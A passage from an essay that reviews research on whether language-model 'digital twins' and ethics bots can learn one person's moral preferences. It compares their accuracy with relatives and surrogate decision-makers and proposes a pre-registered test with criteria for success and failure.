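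A shorter interview would have done nearly as well. Removing four fifths of each transcript at random lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The people in the study may have been easier to predict than most. Another 415 people completed the interview but, according to the recruitment firm's records, did not finish the second round. Their twins were about four points less accurate.

Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

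### The moral questions

On the social and moral questions, the best twin was eight points more accurate than a model given only demographics such as age and politics, and ten points less accurate than participants were when they answered the same questions again. Many of these questions offer only a few answers, so some of the agreement is due to chance. Park and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Participants scored 0.62 against their own earlier answers, the best twin scored 0.40 and the demographic model scored 0.16. The best twin therefore captured a good deal about people's moral opinions that their demographics did not, but it was still much less accurate than asking them again.

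Twins that had only the interview predicted moral opinions poorly, scoring 0.27 on these questions compared with 0.46 on questions about facts and behaviour. This is probably because someone who talks about her life for two hours is likely to mention her job and her marriage but may never say what she thinks about suicide. Twins that had a person's answers to other survey questions did better on moral questions than twins that had the interview. As with the Prius owner, asking people directly about their moral opinions seems more useful than inferring them from the rest of their lives.

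Some of that advantage comes from questions that closely resemble one another. The survey has several questions about suicide, for example, and a twin predicting one answer still had access to at least one of the others. In an earlier test on 100 participants, GPT-4o's accuracy over all topics fell from 64 to 60 per cent when the researchers removed the whole block of related questions. An ethics bot has to work under this harder condition, because its owner will not have answered a similar version of every question her machines will face.

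The twins were much worse at predicting what people did with money. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say. The correlation between participants' gifts and the gifts their twins predicted was 0.13, whether the twin had the interview, the survey answers or both. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins ranked people perfectly by generosity, and 0 would mean they could not rank them at all. The correlation between people's own gifts two weeks apart was 0.45. Across all five games, the twins' average error was no smaller than if they had predicted the average choice for everyone.

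Whether this counts against ethics bots depends on why the twins were wrong. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they apply them when money is at stake. A man may sincerely think he ought to share equally and then keep most of the money. If his twin predicted an equal split, it would correctly identify his moral preference but mispredict his conduct. The games recorded only what people gave, so their results don't show whether a twin erred this way or had too little information about the person.

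The most encouraging result for a builder is that the twins' probabilities were well calibrated. When the researchers asked the twins of 200 participants how probable each answer was, answers given a 70 per cent chance were correct about 70 per cent of the time. A bot based on these twins could therefore ask its owner about the cases in which it was unsure, unlike the overconfident networks in the kidney experiment. The builder would have to request the probabilities, because two runs of the same twin gave the same answer 95 per cent of the time, so asking twice would not reveal its uncertainty.

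### Questions that nobody had asked before

A second group of researchers, based mainly at Columbia University, reached a less favourable conclusion. They started from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset by Olivier Toubia and colleagues in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, digital twins built from these answers scored an average of 72 per cent on questions the researchers had held back, or 88 per cent when scaled by how consistently people repeated their own answers. But those questions came from 16 experiments on biases in judgement and one study of pricing, so the scores are little evidence of how well twins predict moral answers. Many of the experiments are also famous, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) notes that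 nobody outside the companies that make the models can tell whether the training data included descriptions of such tasks.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the same dataset to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share an article or how they felt about algorithms that screen job applicants. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions as each participant, with all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

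The researchers again scored each prediction by its distance from the real answer. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin predicted 6, the twin was off by one step out of a possible six and scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when it was given only each person's demographics and 0.734 when it was given no information about them, while random answers scored 0.629. Hundreds of personal answers therefore added almost nothing to average accuracy.

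They did help the model tell people apart. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic version. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might predict 3 for both. The full twins might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one point for each, just as the demographic model was.

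An ethics bot usually needs an estimate of how strongly a person holds a preference, as well as how she compares with other people. The fact that the Prius owner minds emissions more than her neighbour does isn't enough to determine at what temperature the bot should switch on her air conditioning.

### Why the two pictures differ

The questions explain part of the difference. General Social Survey questions are similar to one another, so the answers in a twin's prompt often bear on the answer it has to predict. The new studies asked about things that the earlier questions had hardly touched. Some of their experiments were also new to the literature, whereas a model may have been trained on the results of a well-known experiment. In one famous study, people tended to stay with the default option. The twins strongly reproduced this effect, but they did not reproduce a default effect in an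 experiment the researchers had designed.

GPT-4.1 is also older than Claude Opus 5.5, but Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none raised the average correlation above 0.23. Their twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The richer profiles in the later, revised study by Park and colleagues overcame this fault. Twins with both the interview and the survey answers agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with a model with no personal information 64 per cent of the time.

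A better model may not be enough, though. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical program on the same personal records and gave it up to 650 other people's answers to the question it was predicting, which the twins did not have. Its correlation with the real answers still stayed below 0.29. If the program was a reasonable one, the records contain little information about these outcomes for any language model to use. The participants may also account for some of the shortfall. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* points out that a low correlation can mean that the twin is bad or that the human answers are hard to predict.

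The mega-study does not report results for moral questions separately, but two of its findings are relevant to them. The twins did better than usual on questions about conflict and helping others, and worse on questions where some answers are more socially respectable than others. On those questions, they seemed biased toward the respectable answers. This would be a serious problem in an ethics bot, which should report its owner's norms even when they differ from those of the people around her.

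### Letting the model ask the questions

In all these tests, researchers chose the questions before they met the participants. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li and colleagues let a language model choose them instead. The model sometimes asked each participant open questions and sometimes invented a difficult case and asked for a verdict. It then used the answers to predict what the person would say about new cases. One of the three subjects was the moral question of when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.

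The model's questions often produced more useful information than participants' own written instructions or labelled examples, and participants said answering questions took less effort. This is active learning again, but without a fixed list of features. A participant who thinks theft is acceptable only if the baker is rich can say so, even if no researcher had thought of the baker's wealth.

Participants also reported that the model's questions raised points they had not thought of. A bot's owner may welcome this, since it makes her opinion more considered. But it makes the test harder to interpret, because the model may be predicting a view that its questions helped to form.

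### Shame, shave and a change of narrator

A digital twin also has to understand the situation it is judging. Two studies give reasons to doubt that it always will, though they tested the general language models from which twins are built, not twins themselves.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) altered the meaning of 30 short descriptions of good and bad actions by changing a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter. One group of people rated the originals from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and another rated the new versions, with 374 participants in all. Four language models rated both sets.

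In one description, someone cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him". People rated this −2.94 on average. When the researchers changed "shame" to "shave", people's average rose to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's moved only from −3.90 to −3.82. In another, someone campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. When the researchers changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully", people's average fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while the model's stayed at about 3.8. Over all 30 descriptions, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on millions of human answers from psychology experiments, did better, but its ratings moved by only 1.25 points.

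The correlation between people's ratings and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.99 for the original descriptions and 0.53 for the new ones. Someone who tested only the originals would have concluded that the model rated actions almost exactly as people do. If a twin reads "shave" as "shame", it will get its owner's opinion wrong however much data it has about her. Participants also disagreed with one another more about many of the reworded actions, and a personal bot is useful because people disagree.

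These models are one or two generations old, and current ones may well detect the missing insult. The experiment is still a reason to be careful about testing a twin on familiar moral examples, because a model is most likely to get those right without reasoning about the example or the person.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, changed the way a story was told and tried to keep its facts the same. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another language model rewrote the posts in various ways, and four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault.

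Trivial edits to a post, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of the models' verdicts, about as many as changed when the models were given the same post again. Retelling the story from another point of view, for example in the third person, altered 24.3 per cent. Instructing the models to give their explanation before the verdict, rather than after it, changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts on the original posts.

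In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice of tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models returned a verdict that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four returned a verdict that he was at fault.

People might react to that sentence in the same way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not ask people to judge the rewritten posts, so their experiment can't show that the models are more easily swayed than we are. It does show a problem for ethics bots built on such models, because some program has to describe the situation to the bot before it can apply its owner's opinions. If the owner's brother asks her for a loan, the description might begin with his debts or with the help he gave her last year, and that choice could decide the bot's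 answer. A detailed profile of the owner might make the bot's verdicts steadier. To find out, somebody would have to repeat these experiments with twins and with the people they represent.

### What the patient would have wanted

One proposed use of digital twins closely resembles the story of Adam and his father. When a patient can't speak for himself, his relatives often have to guess what treatment he would want. An earlier proposal was to predict his wishes from the preferences of people with similar demographics. Critics objected that even accurate predictions of this kind would not respect the patient's autonomy, because they aren't based on his own values or his reasons for holding them.

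Brian Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, which proposed fine-tuning a language model on material from the individual patient, such as his earlier treatment decisions. They argue that recent progress in AI suggests this is technically feasible, and that it would answer some of the critics' worries about autonomy. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin replied that such predictors are neither technically feasible nor ethically desirable.

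Engineers can fine-tune a language model on one person's records, but a proposal can't establish whether the result would predict his wishes. Survey data from Park and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Opinions about suicide were unusually stable, with a correlation of 0.90 between people's answers two weeks apart, compared with an average of 0.81 for the 131 questions in that analysis. Many people therefore probably have settled views about ending life that a program could learn.

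But the best twins matched only 69 per cent of answers about social and moral attitudes, and they had far more direct statements of opinion than most patients leave behind. A patient's old emails may not mention ventilators, and if he has never been seriously ill, his earlier treatment decisions will have been about much smaller matters. The predictor would then have to rely on data about people like him, which is what the critics of the first proposal objected to.

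The family might also not notice this. A table of statistics is obviously about other people, but a twin that answers in the first person, in the patient's own style, sounds like him even when its answer is a guess. Calibrated probabilities would help, because the family could see that the model gave his supposed wish a 55 per cent chance. An ordinary ethics bot could resolve such doubts by asking its owner, but this patient can't answer.

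### Assistants that remember

The digital twins in these studies assess a person's preferences but don't control anything. Peng and colleagues mention that people hope to use twins to negotiate, work or even date on their behalf. A twin that did this would meet the Etzionis' second requirement, which is to act on the preferences it has found.

The closest thing to an ethics bot in wide use is a commercial assistant with a memory. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that ChatGPT could draw on a user's past conversations to make its answers more relevant. Suppose a woman once mentioned that she had stopped eating meat because of how farms treat animals. If the assistant later suggests only vegetarian restaurants, and she lets it book a table, it has acted on her moral preference. That makes it a simple ethics bot by the Etzionis' definition, and a better example than the thermostat.

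It is also an easy case, because she stated both the preference and her reason for it, and a restaurant is an obvious place to apply it. OpenAI presented the feature as a way to make answers more helpful and did not claim that it measures anyone's moral preferences. An ethics bot of the kind the Etzionis described would have to work out from her remark about farms whether she would also object to a leather car seat or a drug tested on mice.

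It would also have to learn from what she does. Park and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use can predict her later behaviour accurately and estimate how likely its predictions are to be right. The Etzionis had in mind records of this sort. But such a model, like Hal, would also predict choices she later regrets, such as ordering a steak.

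## What a decisive test would have to show

No one has tested any of the fitted models or digital twins on the whole task the Etzionis set, which is to learn from one person's ordinary records and then guide her machines in other areas of her life. Before anyone runs such a test, believers and sceptics need to agree on what it would prove and who bears the burden of proof.

### Who has to prove what

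A critic who says that the idea of an ethics bot is incoherent has to show the contradiction, and can't reasonably ask the Etzionis to prove that none exists. A critic who says that the answers aren't computable has to name a task that owners would really give a bot and show that no program can do it.

Whether a program can learn a person's moral preferences from their records is a question for experiment. Anyone who makes a claim either way has to prove it, though someone who suspends judgement does not. A sceptic who says that no program will ever learn a woman's views on charity from her receipts therefore has as much to prove as the Etzionis.

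The builder has to show that a bot is reliable at each job it will do, because the owner and other people bear the consequences of its mistakes. A drug company has the same burden of proof when it claims that a medicine works.

### Agreeing on the rules first

Even good evidence will settle little if either side can reinterpret it afterwards. No failure rules out every possible program, so someone who believes in ethics bots can always reply that a later one might succeed.

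The sceptic can just as safely reply that whatever the bot has learned is not really moral. If it predicts which patient its owner would give a kidney to, he can say that picking one of two patients from a list isn't moral reasoning. If it then predicts her gifts to charity, he can say that those gifts are habits.

Some similar-sounding objections are serious. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, argue that even a very accurate prediction of what a patient would want has less authority than instructions the patient gave deliberately, because giving them was an act of self-determination. That is a good reason to help people write instructions. But the argument applies however accurate the prediction is, so it is no reason to say that the program failed to learn.

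Both sides can avoid these evasions by fixing the criteria before they see any results. The believer has to say how many records and what kind of model would make a fair test, and what score she would accept as a failure. The sceptic has to strike out any questions he doesn't consider moral, and can't object to the rest afterwards. They then give the agreement and the bots' predictions to a third party before the owners answer any of the questions. Psychologists call an experiment that opponents design together an adversarial collaboration.

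### The test

Suppose 200 volunteers each hand over a year of ordinary records from before they heard of the experiment, so that it can't have affected their behaviour. Each volunteer gets two bots. The first learns only from what the volunteer did, such as purchases, journeys and thermostat settings. The second also learns from the volunteer's messages and answers to a few dozen questions about why they did these things.

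The researchers then test both bots on an area of life they have removed from the records. If the bots learned from shopping, travel and heating, the questions might be about giving money away or reporting a colleague's mistake. The researchers also have to remove stray traces of that area, such as a direct debit to a charity, because otherwise a bot could do well by repeating old choices.

Many of the questions should divide people. Boerstler and colleagues called a kidney question controversial if less than 75 per cent of participants agreed on the answer, and uncontroversial if more than 90 per cent did. A pilot study with different participants could sort the new questions the same way.

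Some choices must also have real consequences. In some, the volunteer decides which of two charities will receive £50 of the researchers' money. As with the kidney questions, she gains nothing either way. In others, she can keep the £50 or give it up. The researchers can afford to offer dozens of these choices if they carry out only one, picked at random. If they announce this in advance, she has a reason to take each choice seriously.

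Choices that cost the volunteer money reflect her self-interest as well as her principles, so on a different day she also says what she thinks she ought to do with the £50. The bot has to predict both what she chooses and what she says she ought to do.

Finally, the volunteers answer the same questions again two and four weeks later. The repeats show each person's usual answers and how often she departs from them, which gives her noise ceiling. The researchers can then compare each bot's score with that ceiling and with the scores of a model of the average person and of someone who knows the volunteer well.

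### How a bot can score 82 per cent and know very little

The comparison with the average person matters because raw accuracy can be misleading. If a test has 100 questions, some easy and some hard, and 80 per cent of people give the more popular answer to each, a program that always predicts the popular answer will be right about 80 times for a typical owner, without any information about her. A bot that scores 82 gets only two more answers right, and it could have reached that score in very different ways.

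| Program | Owner's 20 unpopular answers it predicted | Owner's 80 popular answers it got wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the popular answer | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Cautious bot | 4 | 2 | 82 |
| Bold bot | 10 | 8 | 82 |

The researchers should therefore score each bot on the 20 questions where its owner disagrees with the majority. The cautious bot gets 20 per cent of these right and the bold one 50 per cent. The 200 volunteers would supply about 4,000 such disagreements. The researchers should also report how often each bot wrongly predicts that its owner will disagree with the majority, because a bot that always predicted the unpopular answer would get all 20 of these questions right and the other 80 wrong.

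Some of the departures will be slips. Suppose the owner gives her usual answer nine times in ten, whatever the question, and her usual answer is the unpopular one on *x* questions. On any given day she can expect to give

0.9*x* + 0.1(100 − *x*)

unpopular answers. This equals 20 when *x* is 12.5, so only about 11 of her 20 departures reflect a settled disagreement with other people, and the other 9 are slips that no bot could be expected to predict. Counting only the departures she repeats at later sittings removes most of the slips.

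This also gives a fairer measure of the bots' overall success. The owner's noise ceiling is 90 per cent and the popular answers score 80 per cent, so knowing her preferences could add at most ten points. Each bot gained two points, a fifth of the possible improvement.

Bots built on language models may need this check more than most. Dickerson and colleagues put 14 kidney questions to eight language models 60 times each, without telling them anything about a particular person. The models gave the less common answer between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent of the time, whereas 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority. Unsurprisingly, a single model's answers vary less than those of many different people. But a bot built on such a model starts with nearly the same answer for everybody, so its owner's records have to change that answer whenever her view is unusual.

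### How much relatives know

Most of the evidence on how well people predict the wishes of someone close to them comes from medicine. Surrogates are the relatives or other people who make treatment decisions for patients who can't. To test their predictions, researchers ask people who can still decide for themselves what treatment they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers.

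*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 151 imaginary cases. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, then compared surrogates with a rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that he will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Otherwise it predicts that he doesn't. In the cases where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that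 these cases were easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates did better than 68 per cent. Even so, surrogates who knew the patient were no more accurate overall than a rule that makes the same prediction for every patient in a given condition.

They might still have resembled the bold bot, recognising many unusual wishes but raising as many false alarms. A study also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, by Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), gives enough detail to check this. The researchers asked 200 emergency department patients, none of them there for a stroke, how they would want doctors to treat them in four hypothetical stroke cases. The patients' chosen surrogates considered the same cases, and their answers matched the patients' 76.5 per cent of the time. Always predicting the more popular answer would have matched 81 per cent of the time.

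In one case, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and a procedure to remove the clot. The surrogates' answers matched the patients' in 87 per cent of pairs, but only 19 patients wanted the procedure, and the surrogates identified two of them. Over all four cases, the surrogates identified 53 of the 151 unpopular answers.

Bryant and colleagues warn that statistics that correct for chance can make surrogates look worse than they are, because when almost everybody gives the same answer, two people who rarely disagree can still get a low score. This is a fair point if we want to know whether a surrogate will usually decide correctly. But a personal ethics bot is useful mainly when its owner differs from other people. Even supporters of predicting patients' wishes from those of similar people require, as *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*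 does, that the patient's preferences not be too idiosyncratic.

Later studies have found similar accuracy. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed research on surrogates in real or imagined cases of dementia and found a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with a range from 33 to 100. Both extremes come from one study of 14 pairs. All the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, but only a third of those who heard a description did. Such a small study is weak evidence, but it suggests that surrogates may fail because they misunderstand the situation rather than the person.

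Surrogates can also be too confident. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over who lived with a partner or spouse. More than 80 per cent said they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well. Depending on the question, between 35 and 81 per cent gave exactly the right answer. Even on whether choosing where to die was important to their partner, 42 per cent were wrong.

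*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used Swiss data from the same European survey to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Its models did better than partners and were right up to 70.6 per cent of the time. But in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, which draws on the same survey, 65.2 per cent of respondents wanted resuscitation, so predicting "yes" for everyone would be right about 65 per cent of the time. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the models seem to have improved on that by about five percentage points.

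So a bot that outperforms its owner's husband may not have achieved much. The test should still include relatives, because if one of them recognises the owner's unusual opinions, those opinions can be learned. Relatives might also do better on everyday moral questions than on questions about ventilators, since they see each other make everyday choices. The researchers would have to tell them clearly to predict what the owner would say. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

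A decisive test would also have to judge relatives' predictions against a noise ceiling, the highest accuracy possible given that patients' own preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their treatment preferences in ways that nobody could have predicted.

### Overrides, reasons and the moral Turing test

A builder might prefer to measure a bot in use by counting how often its owner overrides it. This is easy, and it covers the decisions that affect her. But owners can miss mistakes, as Nest owners did, and even a decision they notice and let stand may not reflect their settled view. In Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment, a window showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They went back less than 2 per cent of the time, even on the divisive pairs, where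 about one answer in seven differed from the person's usual one.

Researchers could test whether override rates show how well a bot has learned its owner's moral preferences by occasionally substituting a decision from a stranger's bot, with the owner's consent and where little is at stake. If the owner overrides the stranger's bot no more often than her own, a low override rate is not evidence that her bot has learned her preferences.

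Researchers could also ask the owner about the bot's reasons. Funer and Hempeler report that several critics of programs for predicting patients' wishes want the decision to rest on reasons the patient would have endorsed. An ethics bot's owner can say for herself whether she endorses the bot's reasons. She may agree with an explanation merely because it is fluent, so researchers could show her two unlabelled explanations for the same decision, one from her bot and one from somebody else's, and see which she recognises as hers.

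The owner should have the relevant facts when she reflects. Only 9.3 per cent of participants in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* correctly estimated how many 70-year-olds survive resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who overestimated the number were more likely to want resuscitation. A program could correctly predict that someone wants resuscitation and still be wrong about what she would want if she knew the odds. Testers could therefore give owners the facts on some questions and ask them again, and could also ask a month later whether they regret what the bot did.

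Another possible standard is the moral Turing test, which the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed in 2000. An interrogator talks about morality with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. This favours machines that talk well, so Allen and colleagues considered a version in which the interrogator compares descriptions of what the person and the machine did. The interrogator might then recognise the machine because it behaved better than people do, so they suggested asking which of the two had acted less morally.

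Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in *Against the moral Turing test* (2016) that a test based on imitation is open to deception, lets machines pass despite poor reasoning and may accept worse conduct than they are capable of. They preferred verification, in which designers make a system's reasoning transparent and its behaviour predictable enough for others to check.

The objection that the moral Turing test rewards imitation has less force against an ethics bot, which is supposed to match its owner. But a bot could pass the test by sounding like a decent person while knowing nothing about its owner. A better version would ask the owner's sister to tell the owner's verdicts from the bot's, with both in the same plain wording so that she couldn't judge by style. Verification would also help, since an inspector might find that a bot ignores its owner's records and relies on her age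 and postcode. But a transparent bot can still be wrong about its owner, so its predictions would still need testing.

### What would count as failure

The researchers should repeat the test with more records and with each new generation of models, and measure how much of the gap between the popular answers and the noise ceiling the bots close. Suppose three months of records closed 15 per cent of the gap, one year 22 per cent, three years 24 per cent and ten years 25 per cent, and two further generations of models did no better. The volunteers would have settled opinions that differ from the majority's, but more records of the same kind and better models would do little to help the bots find them. This would count heavily against the idea that moral preferences can be learned from conduct.

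If the bots trained only on behaviour failed, the implications for ethics bots in general would depend on the other results. If the volunteers' relatives closed 60 per cent of the gap, the opinions would be learnable, and the bots probably lacked something the relatives had, such as years of hearing the owner argue. If the bots with messages and explanations also succeeded, the Etzionis would have been wrong to rely on behaviour but right that someone could build an ethics bot. The worst result for the project would be if relatives and both kinds of bot closed the same small part of the gap, which would suggest that people's distinctive moral opinions don't follow from anything others can observe about them.

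Bots might also do well in the areas they learned from and badly everywhere else. That would count against the single profile, but someone could still have one bot for her car and another for her donations. A good average score would also not be a success if the bots did badly for the volunteers who disagreed with the majority most often.

The two sides have to choose their thresholds in advance, and any choice will be somewhat arbitrary. They might agree that closing half the gap in a new area of life counts as success, and that closing less than a tenth after three generations of models, with no upward trend, counts as failure. Anything in between would leave the question open.

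Even closing half the gap would show only that a program can learn a good deal about one person's moral preferences. In the invented example, the bot would give 85 correct answers out of 100, and its owner would want to know how serious the 15 mistakes were likely to be before letting it send her money anywhere.
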